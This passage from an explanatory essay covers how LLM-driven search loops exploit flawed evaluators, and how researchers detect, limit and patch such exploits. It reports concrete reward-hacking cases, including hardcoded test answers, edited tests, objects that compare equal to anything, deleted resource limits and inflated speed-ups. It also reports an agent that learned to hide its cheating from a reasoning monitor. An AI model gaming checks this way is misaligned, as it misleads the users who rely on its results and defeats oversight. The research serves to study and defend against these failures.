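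The rate also depends on how long the search runs. If Poudel and colleagues had stopped their long search after 1,100 rounds, its best program would have been a genuine rule.

None of these studies randomly sampled the searches that people run, and each could find only the flaws it looked for. Oved and colleagues checked whether programs had done all the work and reported the right prices, so they could have missed other kinds of flaws. In the kernel study, a language model made most of the judgments about exploits, and it could have missed some exploits or flagged legitimate kernels.

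Large exploits are also easier to notice, because a fivefold lead or a compressed cache that works almost as well as a full one gives researchers a reason to inspect the program. On Cloudcast, the false price only raised EvoX's lead over sampling from 5% to 8%, which would have looked like an ordinary result.

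## Repairing the evaluator and limiting the search

A remedy for exploits can lower the evaluator's false positive rate, keep the search from reaching some exploits, or reduce search pressure. Most remedies take computing time, and many also make the evaluator reject some correct candidates.

### Better tests

The HumanEval+ tests, which Stroebl and colleagues used as their held-out check, came from EvalPlus, a tool described in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). EvalPlus needs a correct reference program for each task. It gives ChatGPT this program with some example inputs and prompts it to write more demanding ones. It then changes these inputs at random to produce many more, keeping each input's type, so that a list of numbers stays a list of numbers. It runs the candidate program and the reference program on every input and counts the candidate as wrong if their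 outputs ever differ. Because a large test suite is slow to run, EvalPlus can also pick a smaller set of tests that catches errors about as well.

The extra tests matter most for strong models, since by Iyengar's count the original tests accepted nearly a third of GPT-4o's wrong programs. If a model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept every correct program, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% raises the accuracy ceiling from 71% to 96%.

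The method needs a reference program, so it works for benchmarks and for speeding up existing programs, but not for problems that nobody has solved. It can also reject a valid program when the task allows more than one correct answer.

The model that writes the test inputs may also overlook the same cases as the model that writes the programs. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) starts from the benchmark's own inputs because a model's code might look better on inputs generated by that same model.

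### Smaller edits

More tests don't help if a candidate can change the code that enforces the rules. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran evolutionary search on ten computer-systems tasks. They found exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make small edits.

In one task, the model had to assign AI models to GPUs. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPUs' memory limit, so checking the limit caused an error. The program caught the error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes. A full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

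The model can't use the first exploit if the memory limit is outside the part of the file it can edit. But the software has to enforce that boundary, as the second KV-cache exploit showed. Restricting edits also can't prevent an exploit in the output itself. In a load-balancing task, the search got a good score by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was supposed to balance. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the evaluator to require at least one copy of every component.

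Small edits keep each program close to its parent, so the search may miss solutions with a different structure. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Their examples show how a full rewrite can go wrong, but not how much more often full rewrites go wrong than small edits.

### Protected measurement

One can also let the model edit everything and protect only the measurement. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) did this in a search for faster ways to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. A candidate could change any of the code, but when the candidate ran, the evaluator overwrote the settings that determined the test: the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation texts.

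The evaluator also substituted its own loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text. Without this, a candidate could have reached the required accuracy by measuring it differently. Jin and colleagues accept that the substitution also prevents the search from finding genuine improvements to the loss function. In a run of about 900 programs, the search cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. The protections therefore left room for progress, though this result doesn't show how many exploits they prevented.

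The evidence is better for running the evaluator where the candidate can't reach it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, copied only the expected output files into a fresh environment that held the tests. They told strong models to get full marks without doing the task, so the results measure which exploits those models can reach, not how often an ordinary search ends in one.

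On 53 KernelBench tasks, isolation (which here included timing the kernel in a separate process) reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at exploiting the evaluator from 93.1% to 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 85.5% to zero. Honest solutions passed at least as often as they had without isolation. But when the attackers could read the evaluator's code, they still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, because isolation had removed the exploits that were easy to find and left many others.

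### A second agent that looks for exploits

AlphaEvolve's critique agent checks the set-up before a run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that instead has a second agent inspect each program after the evaluator scores it. If the agent decides a program exploits the evaluator, Vesper doesn't use that program as a parent. This can stop an exploit from spreading to later programs, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

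The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. They ran each set-up twice with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. The table shows the runs in which the model had no access to a database of earlier attempts.

| Model | Second agent | Programs per run | Highest score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
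| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

With GPT-5.2-Codex, the second agent flagged 7.8% of the programs and kept one with an absurd score from being selected as the best, but the best valid program was no better than without the agent. When the model did have access to the database, the best valid score was slightly lower with the second agent than without it. The inspections used enough tokens to produce about a third more programs. The agent flagged none of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's programs, so inspecting them used tokens without any benefit.

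Ishibashi and colleagues obtained the valid scores without the second agent by discarding every score above 3. This rule can't discard a valid score. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. A second agent could be more useful on a task without such a bound. Two runs on one task are too few to show whether it improves the search.

### Why more judges can lower accuracy

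A majority vote among several judges works well if each judge is usually right and their errors are independent. But judges often accept the same wrong answers, and then a majority vote can accept more of them than a single judge would.

Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k judges accepts a correct answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The odds at the accuracy ceiling are then p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k. Going from one judge to k judges therefore lowers the ceiling on a task exactly when

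F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

The vote does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of accepting any answer in the same 40% of wrong answers, and never accepts the other wrong answers. One judge then accepts 28% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts the full 40%, because most of its members accept each answer in that group. If each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 90%, the panel accepts nearly all correct answers. For a model that is right half the time, the ceiling falls from 76% to 71%.

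Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A language model picked at random from a group of eight made each judgment. The table compares one judgment with the majority of nine judgments on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Effect of nine judgments instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
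| Tasks where the ceiling moved in the direction shown | 61% (down) | 86% (up) |
| Average ceiling | 71.7% and 71.8%, practically unchanged | Up from 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in measured accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. The overall rates met the condition for harm, but the extra judgments mostly had no effect. On GPQA, the extra judgments clearly helped.

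The extra judgments also leave less of the budget for new answers. When a judgment used as much of the budget as an answer, always using nine judgments gave accuracy 1.7 points below the best possible split on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. So even where more judging raises the highest accuracy the search can reach, a loop with a small budget may do better with more answers and fewer judgments.

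### Stopping early and giving up

A loop can stop as soon as the evaluator accepts a candidate. In Iyengar's simulations of CodeContests, this gave about the same accuracy as using the whole budget, while using 5% to 25% less. Applying the savings to unsolved tasks raised accuracy by about half a point. But stopping early doesn't make the accepted answer more reliable.

To return fewer wrong answers with the same evaluator, the loop has to give up on some tasks. Suppose a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, and returning nothing is neutral. An accepted answer is then worth returning only if it is correct with probability above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. Answers accepted on later attempts come mostly from hard tasks and are less likely to be correct, so this threshold limits the number of attempts. The limit also makes the loop give up on some tasks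 it would have solved. Setting the limit requires some answers with known labels, because the evaluator's verdicts alone don't show how often it is wrong.

A stricter passing score also makes a loop give up more often, but it suits only loops with several attempts. For coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's method of planning from a small labelled sample used no judge with one attempt, a lenient passing score with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Using the same passing score for every budget was 2.6 percentage points worse than the best choice.

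### Discounting extreme scores

When the evaluator gives scores, drawing fewer candidates reduces search pressure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much selection by an imperfect score must lower true quality. It also proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the best amount of selection, and reports that limiting selection this way beats ordinary best-of-N with little overhead. Finding that amount requires some information about true quality from outside the score.

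Another approach changes the selection rule so that extra candidates don't make the results worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can be optimal if N is chosen well and the model produces good answers often enough, but that when N is large, it selects answers the evaluator overrates. The paper proposes InferenceTimePessimism, a rule that discounts scores that may be unreliable, and proves that it is optimal and that its performance doesn't get worse as N grows.

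*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar guarantee by penalising selection that moves too far from the model's usual output, since rare outputs are more likely to be exploits. The strength of the penalty is set separately from N, so one can raise N without making the search more extreme.

The earlier example shows why this helps. One candidate in 10,000 was an exploit that got the top score, and all other scores had bell-shaped errors. Suppose we pick a candidate at random from the top 1% instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With a large number of candidates, exploits make up about 1% of that group, so we pick an exploit about 1% of the time.

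| Candidates | Average true quality, highest score | Average true quality, random pick from top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.07 | about 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | about 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | about 1.9 |

The cautious rule never collapses, but it does slightly worse than picking the highest-scoring candidate with a well-chosen N. The 1% cutoff is also a guess, because if exploits made up 1% of candidates, they would fill the whole group. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* likewise notes that its penalty needs tuning, and expects ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where performance doesn't have to keep rising with N.

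Both guarantees apply to sampling from a fixed model. In evolutionary search, exploits spread, so the same rule could choose from a group containing only exploits.

### Patching one loophole at a time

People usually fix an evaluator after they discover an exploit, but how much this can achieve is disputed. One argument for patching is that a repair is permanent. If it only adds a check and doesn't reject correct candidates, the false positive rate falls and the accuracy ceiling can only rise. The argument against patching is that the search may find another flaw that the user doesn't yet know about.

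How much a repair helps depends partly on how the loop selects candidates. Suppose an evaluator has ten flaws, and each is exploited in one attempt in 10,000. If the evaluator only accepts or rejects, fixing five of the flaws halves the false positive rate and so doubles the odds that an accepted answer is correct. If every exploit outscores every real solution and the loop keeps the best of 10,000 candidates, fixing five flaws barely helps, because the candidates will almost certainly still include an exploit.

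| Flaws fixed | Chance that an exploit wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 9 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 0% |

The last patch to such an evaluator solves the problem, but someone who sees one exploit after another before then may conclude that patching is hopeless.

Zhong and colleagues automated the process with three agents. One tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task, one patches the evaluator, and one checks that honest solutions still pass. On KernelBench, whose tasks share an evaluator, they ran 14 rounds and tested the patched versions with 15 publicly reported exploit strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 62% to 17% after two rounds, rose to 41% after five, and was zero from the eighth round on.

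The researchers measured these figures after loosening patches that blocked honest kernels. Before the loosening, the rate after five rounds was 5%, but the evaluator also rejected all of Gemini's honest solutions. The patches had disabled the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels. The honest check on KernelBench didn't reveal this because, to save computing time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution that never called the function.

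The attacking agent, which could read the evaluator's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended, so a success rate of zero for the known exploits didn't mean that the evaluator had no others. One exploit slowed the baseline instead of speeding up the kernel, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No attacker found this exploit in 49 attempts on the same task without access to the code.

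Zeng and colleagues then measured how attack success changes over successive repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, attacked and patched the evaluators of 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often attacks by the stronger Claude Opus 5 then succeeded.

| State of the evaluator | Honest solutions that passed | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with access to the evaluator's code |
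|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Each set of repairs made attackers who could read the code less successful, and honest solutions lost only about two points compared with the original. This supports patching, but the gains shrank quickly, and after 15 rounds these attackers still usually succeeded.

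Success rates also varied between tasks. After the last round, at least one of three attacks without hints succeeded on 17.6% of the tasks. If every task had had the average success rate of 12.1%, that figure would have been about 32%. The remaining exploits were therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, and patching had worked on most of the others, as far as three attempts can show.

Some flaws became visible only after earlier repairs. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. An attacker disabled the function the tests used to compare results, so the patching agent wrote a separate comparison function. The next attack overwrote that function, and the patching agent moved the comparison into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another repair.

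For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 attacks on each unrepaired evaluator and then repaired it once. On the Astropy task, all three of Opus 5's attacks beat the evaluator repaired once, and none beat the one from the full loop. Across the 102 tasks, with the same checks on honest solutions, Opus 5 again had access to the code and succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after the single repair and 63.1% after the full loop.

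Those checks keep patching from doing harm. Without them, the loop reduced Opus 5's success rate to 57.5%, but honest solutions passed only 71.2% of the time. Such a repair lowers both the false positive rate and the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct work, so it may not raise the ceiling.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives evidence for the other side. In it, a model trains in simulated historical settings, such as drug patents and credit cards, while new rules are added to close the loopholes it finds. When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five settings, scores levelled off early but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so the model complied with the wording and kept using the exploit.

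The two results are compatible because a rule that only describes the last exploit doesn't fix the underlying flaw, whereas Zeng and colleagues' patches changed the tests and which files reached them. A new attack on the repaired evaluator then showed whether the repair had worked.

### When the evaluator and the generator learn together

Another way to keep up with the search is to keep training the evaluator on the generator's latest output. A reward model then learns from the unusual answers that selection favours, which may have been missing from its earlier training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach and describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the decline in true quality, though each round brought a smaller gain.

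Retraining doesn't help if the new labels contain the old errors. Some systems use the same model to generate answers and to judge them, so a mistake the model can't recognise earns a reward and becomes more common. Wang and colleagues warn that without outside information, the evaluator and the generator can end up using the same shortcuts. They cite a system that failed to build a reliable internal judge from its own signals alone and needed human preference data.

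A generator can also learn to get around a better evaluator. Baker and colleagues used a second model to monitor a coding agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating, which caught more exploits than monitoring the agent's actions alone. But when they included the monitor's verdict in the training reward, the agent learned to keep cheating without stating its intentions in its reasoning.

One possible answer is to train the evaluator on the generator's exploits, which resembles the loops of attack and repair. Zhong and colleagues point out that an attacker from the same generation as the model it stands in for will probably find the same exploits. Sharing the generator's habits therefore helps a model find loopholes, even though sharing its mistakes makes a model worse at judging whether an answer is correct.

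An attacker can still miss exploits that a more creative one would find. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' loop cut the success rate of Gemini's own attacks from 39% to 17%, but exploits devised by people still succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%. The pass rate of legitimate solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%.

For some tasks, patching the evaluator is not enough. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. The tests cannot distinguish an overwritten file from a merely deleted one because they have no access to the underlying disk. The test environment would have to be rebuilt to make the difference observable.

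## Whether the evaluator or the model sets the limit

The claim that the evaluator decides how far a search loop can reach rests on four premises:

1. Practical evaluators accept some wrong candidates.
2. A long enough search produces such candidates.
3. Selection keeps them.
4. A better model doesn't get rid of them.

If all four conditions hold, a long search ends in exploits of the evaluator, and only a better evaluator can help. The argument also depends on the model otherwise producing a correct solution, because even a perfect evaluator can't select one that the model never produces.

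### Evaluators that accept nothing wrong

Some evaluators don't accept wrong candidates. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem. On circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, where a program checks the finished object, the IBM audit found no invalid winner in 240 runs.

A defender of the argument can reply that the error has only moved to the theorem's statement, since a proof checker can't verify that the theorem in Lean is the one the mathematician meant, and a search can exploit the difference. But a theorem's statement is usually short, and people can check it before the search starts. A test suite has to handle any program the model writes, so its flaws are much harder to find in advance. The premise therefore holds for most test suites, simulators and model judges, but it can fail for a carefully stated mathematical problem.

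### Exploits the model may never propose

A flaw in the evaluator does no harm until the generator proposes a candidate that exploits it. If only one candidate in ten million does, the flaw hardly matters in a loop with 1,000 candidates.

How often a model exploits the same flaw can depend heavily on the prompt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so a program could pass only by violating its description. For example, a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the description implies 4. The prompts told models not to modify the tests. GPT-5 passed 92% of one set of these tasks with a loose prompt, but only 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and point out any flawed tests. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks.

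On tasks based on SWE-bench, hiding the tests from models reduced exploits to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and the exploit rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

Tests that reject correct work may also encourage exploits. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with most of the tests in a folder that the agents could read and edit. On nine problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test answers on four of these nine and on only one of the other 145. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the other 145. The difference is large, although only nine problems had such tests.

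A low rate of exploits protects a short search better than a long one. If 1% of attempts on a task are exploits, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one. But the 1% in *ImpossibleBench* is a share of tasks, so the exploits could come from a few tasks on which the model nearly always cheats.

In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on the faulty transaction scheduler found the exploit that leaves out almost every transaction. Someone who ran the method once would have had a 5% chance of seeing the exploit, compared with 15% for three runs chosen at random from the 40 and 76% for 20 runs. Researchers often report one to three runs, so most of them would have thought that the evaluator worked.

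### Honest solutions that outscore exploits

Selection keeps an exploit only if no honest candidate scores higher. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that kept an exploit. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that mostly check one feature at a time, while a held-out suite checks whether the features work together.

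One task was to write a C compiler. During the search, the agent produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and looked up their expected outputs in a table. The search selected this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

A complete compiler would have won, though. The benchmark's reference compiler passes every visible test, and no exploit can score above 100%. When a legitimate solution can reach the maximum score, a sufficiently good model can at least tie with any exploit. Speed and throughput have no such maximum. A schedule with only three of the 300 transactions finishes sooner than any complete schedule, so even a better model would not have won with a complete schedule.

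Some exploits also score badly. Claude Code hardcoded answers in three cases on Gabor and colleagues' 145 sound problems. The hardcoded answers covered only a few of the tests, and at least two of the three programs failed the visible suite.

### Better models and the odds formula

For pass-or-fail evaluators, the odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) × t/f, where p is the share of the model's answers that are right, t is the share of right answers the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A higher p raises these odds even if the evaluator stays the same. A model that improves from 20% to 50% correct quadruples them. If t didn't change, f would have to quadruple to cancel that gain.

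In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one judge's false positive rate was 2.6 times as high for a strong model as for a weak one. Ignoring small changes in t, the stronger model has a higher ceiling with this judge only if its odds of being right are more than 2.6 times the weaker model's. An increase in accuracy from 20% to 50% is enough, but an increase from 20% to 35% isn't.

A better model does help in many pass-or-fail loops. It helps less when the loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, because the loop will select an exploit that outscores everything else, however good the other candidates are. A better model can help there only by producing exploits less often.

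### The same candidates with different evaluators

Researchers can measure the evaluator's effect directly by keeping the candidate answers fixed and changing only the evaluator. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, had a small open model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, write 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, then selected one answer per question in several ways. Some of the evaluators were copies of an exact answer checker with a share of its verdicts flipped at random.

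| How the answer was selected | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no selection | 20.9% |
| Exact checker, half of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| Exact checker, 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Majority vote, no evaluator | 45.5% |
| Exact checker, 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Exact checker | 77.2% |

The candidates were the same in every row, so the whole difference between 21% and 77% comes from selection. The exact checker reached 77%, which is the coverage of the 32 answers. On the other 23% of questions, none of the answers was right, so no evaluator could have picked a correct one.

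If the model had been right 20.9% of the time on every question, the odds formula would predict about 70% correct when one verdict in ten is flipped. The measured figure was 53% because the success rate varied widely between questions.

Random flips are fairly mild errors, since a model can't learn to produce answers that benefit from them. Hou showed this by also using the evaluators as a training reward. In two runs with 10% of verdicts flipped, the model kept 91% and 106% of the improvement it made with the exact checker, whereas selection kept only 57% of its gain. Random errors mostly average out over many training examples, but a single wrong verdict can change which answer is selected.

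Consistent flaws in an evaluator don't average out. When the reward depended only on format, the model learned to format 97% of its answers correctly but kept just 30% and 16% of the improvement in accuracy. Most flaws in real test suites are consistent, because the same program exploits them every time.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven evaluators on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. Four were artificial and rejected 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. The other three used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. Qwen3-8B submitted eight programs per problem, and the researchers measured what share of the accepted programs were correct.

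Filtering the model's own samples, majority voting, and rewriting the prompt after each failure all worked less well as the evaluator got weaker. Extra samples improved the filtered results mainly when the evaluator was strong, which fits the claim that the evaluator sets the limit.

Yoshiyama and colleagues' own method did about equally well with all seven evaluators. One version of the model writes practice problems related to the target problem, along with tests and a reference solution. A second version trains on them and then attempts the target. With the evaluator that accepts everything, the method raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. That evaluator gave no help, so the gain came from improving the model, and more sampling could not produce it.

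The method still needs tests for the practice problems, and the version that writes these problems can drift towards ones that earn a reward without being useful. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved in at most 10% of attempts, the gain was close to zero. With the strongest evaluators, the original model did slightly better than the trained one, because the evaluator could pick out its rare correct programs.

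A better evaluator isn't always available. Zhou and colleagues measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50%. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for judges that were much better at mathematics. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of the cases where judges rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake. If the generator and the judge are both language models, the same lack of ability can limit both.

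### The same evaluator with different models

Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models in AlphaEvolve. One cost about 15 times as much as the other per input token and 30 times as much per output token. One test problem was an autocorrelation inequality, where the task is roughly to find a non-negative function whose combination with a shifted copy of itself has the lowest possible peak.

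The cheap model was weaker but made up for it with more search, needing about twice as many calls as the expensive one. Each call cost so much less that running the cheap model many times was still the least expensive way to beat the best published result, at a few dollars in total.

A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. The cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions. That doesn't prove it never would, but the difference between the models can't be due to the evaluator.

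Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

Zhao and colleagues compared many more models, giving them all the same tests. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests. The models therefore looked about equally good on the visible tests, even though the quality of the finished programs depended heavily on which model wrote them.

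### Whether stronger models exploit more

Stronger models make fewer accidental errors, but they can be better at finding flaws in the evaluator. On contradictory tasks based on SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited the tests more often. GPT-5, the best performer in the study, exploited them on 76% of the tasks in one set.

The models' methods also differed. In one analysis, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which making the files read-only prevents. GPT-5 and o3 often used subtler methods, including two that read-only tests don't stop. Some programs returned an object that counted as equal to any value, and others tracked how often a function had run and gave a different answer each time.

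There is also evidence that stronger models exploit less. GPT-5 exploited only 2.9% of the tasks in a similar set based on shorter programming problems. The newer Claude models in the study cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers, but the exploit rate fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models.

In *SpecBench*, the gap between visible and held-out results was also smaller for stronger models, though it was still large for some good ones, at 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. But deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. These programs had overfitted to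 the visible tests, a failure that a more capable model is more likely to avoid.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's ability from its tendency to cheat when it fails. Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability p and, when it doesn't, uses an exploit with probability u. Exploits then make up (1 − p) × u of its attempts. The table uses invented numbers.

| Model | Honest success, p | Exploits when it fails, u | Exploits among all attempts | Exploits on a task it can't solve |
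|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Stronger | 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

The stronger model produces fewer exploits than the weaker one on the first task, but five times as many on a task that neither can solve. *ImpossibleBench* measures only the second situation, since its tasks have no honest solution. Gabor and colleagues also warn that the falling exploit rate among Anthropic's models may mean only that exploits now occur on harder tasks than those in their benchmark.

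This matters for search loops because people usually run long searches on tasks where p is small. On such tasks, a stronger model's tendency to exploit the evaluator is more important than its average benchmark performance. The models in these experiments are no longer current, so their exact rates are weak evidence about newer models.

### Limits that come from neither

The prompt alone can determine whether a model produces correct answers for an evaluator to select. With the same answer checker, Hou's model answered 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples and 18.3% when it contained three. At a success rate of 0.08%, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts can't be more than about 2.5%, compared with the 77% that the exact checker reached in the selection experiment.

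An evaluator can also limit a search when its scores are accurate but don't show which small changes are progress. A stricter evaluator wouldn't remove this limit. In the problem of seven cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by counting the touching pairs. But a small change that brings two cylinders closer wouldn't alter that count, so the search would have no sign of progress. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked faster and better. Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend smooth scores for incremental search.

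Expert advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets. In a grid with q points along each side, where q is a perfect square, the system at first found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched it. For q near 10,000, q log q is about 92,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

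Georgiev and colleagues say that experts on a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. This makes it hard to know how much of a discovery to credit to the model, the evaluator or the person who wrote the prompt. Davis (2025) had complained about this in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* when Google DeepMind announced the system, because the company had not said how much human time, how many different settings or how much computing the results took.

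In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried to separate some of these influences. They spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four problems. A method that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, regardless of their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its results could partly reflect bad luck.

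How the researchers stated the problem mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, where lower bounds are better, the best earlier bound was 0.3523 and every method reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and the score was easier to optimise. For the same $20, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. The identical results suggest that 0.3521 was close to the best value the original formulation allowed. If so, better selection couldn't have achieved the second improvement without the reformulation.

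On another task in the same study, a noisy evaluator set the limit. The methods designed sequences of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions, and the researchers selected designs by their accuracy on a small set of questions. The selected designs' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, and they did worse than a majority vote. When the researchers gave the most promising designs a longer test before choosing, independent sampling produced one about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

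How a loop divides its budget between runs and rounds can also limit its score. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran each method 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run. They then calculated the expected best score for every combination of fewer runs and fewer rounds. On the request-scheduling task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds.

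The best method can also depend on the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluator checks the finished object, AdaEvolve was ahead of EvoX when each had one run, but EvoX was slightly ahead when each had 40. A single stalled run therefore doesn't show that the model or the evaluator sets the limit.

### Finding out which limit applies

For a particular loop, one can find out which limit applies by running it on tasks that have a held-out check and recording three figures as N grows:

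- For coverage, a candidate counts as correct if it passes the held-out check.
- The measured score is the share of tasks on which the evaluator accepts the selected candidate.
- The held-out result is the share of tasks on which the selected candidate passes the held-out check.

Better selection could add at most the difference between coverage and the held-out result. Closing the gap between coverage and 100% requires better or more candidates. In Hou's experiment with 10% of verdicts flipped, selection errors lowered the result by 24 percentage points and missing correct answers lowered it by 23, so the two limits were about equally important. With the format check, selection errors lowered the result by 56 points.

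For graded tasks, the best held-out score among all candidates can replace coverage. In the search for a C compiler, the better of the two programs scored 43% on the held-out tests, but the selected one scored zero. The evaluator therefore lowered the score by at least 43 points. Perfect selection between the two would still have left the result 57 points short of the reference compiler.

How the figures change with N shows whether more search is worthwhile.

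| As N grows | Likely limit | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and the held-out result both rise | The budget | Draw more candidates |
| Coverage levels off and the held-out result stays close to it | The candidates | Try another model, prompt or formulation |
| Coverage rises but the held-out result levels off | The evaluator | Add stricter checks |
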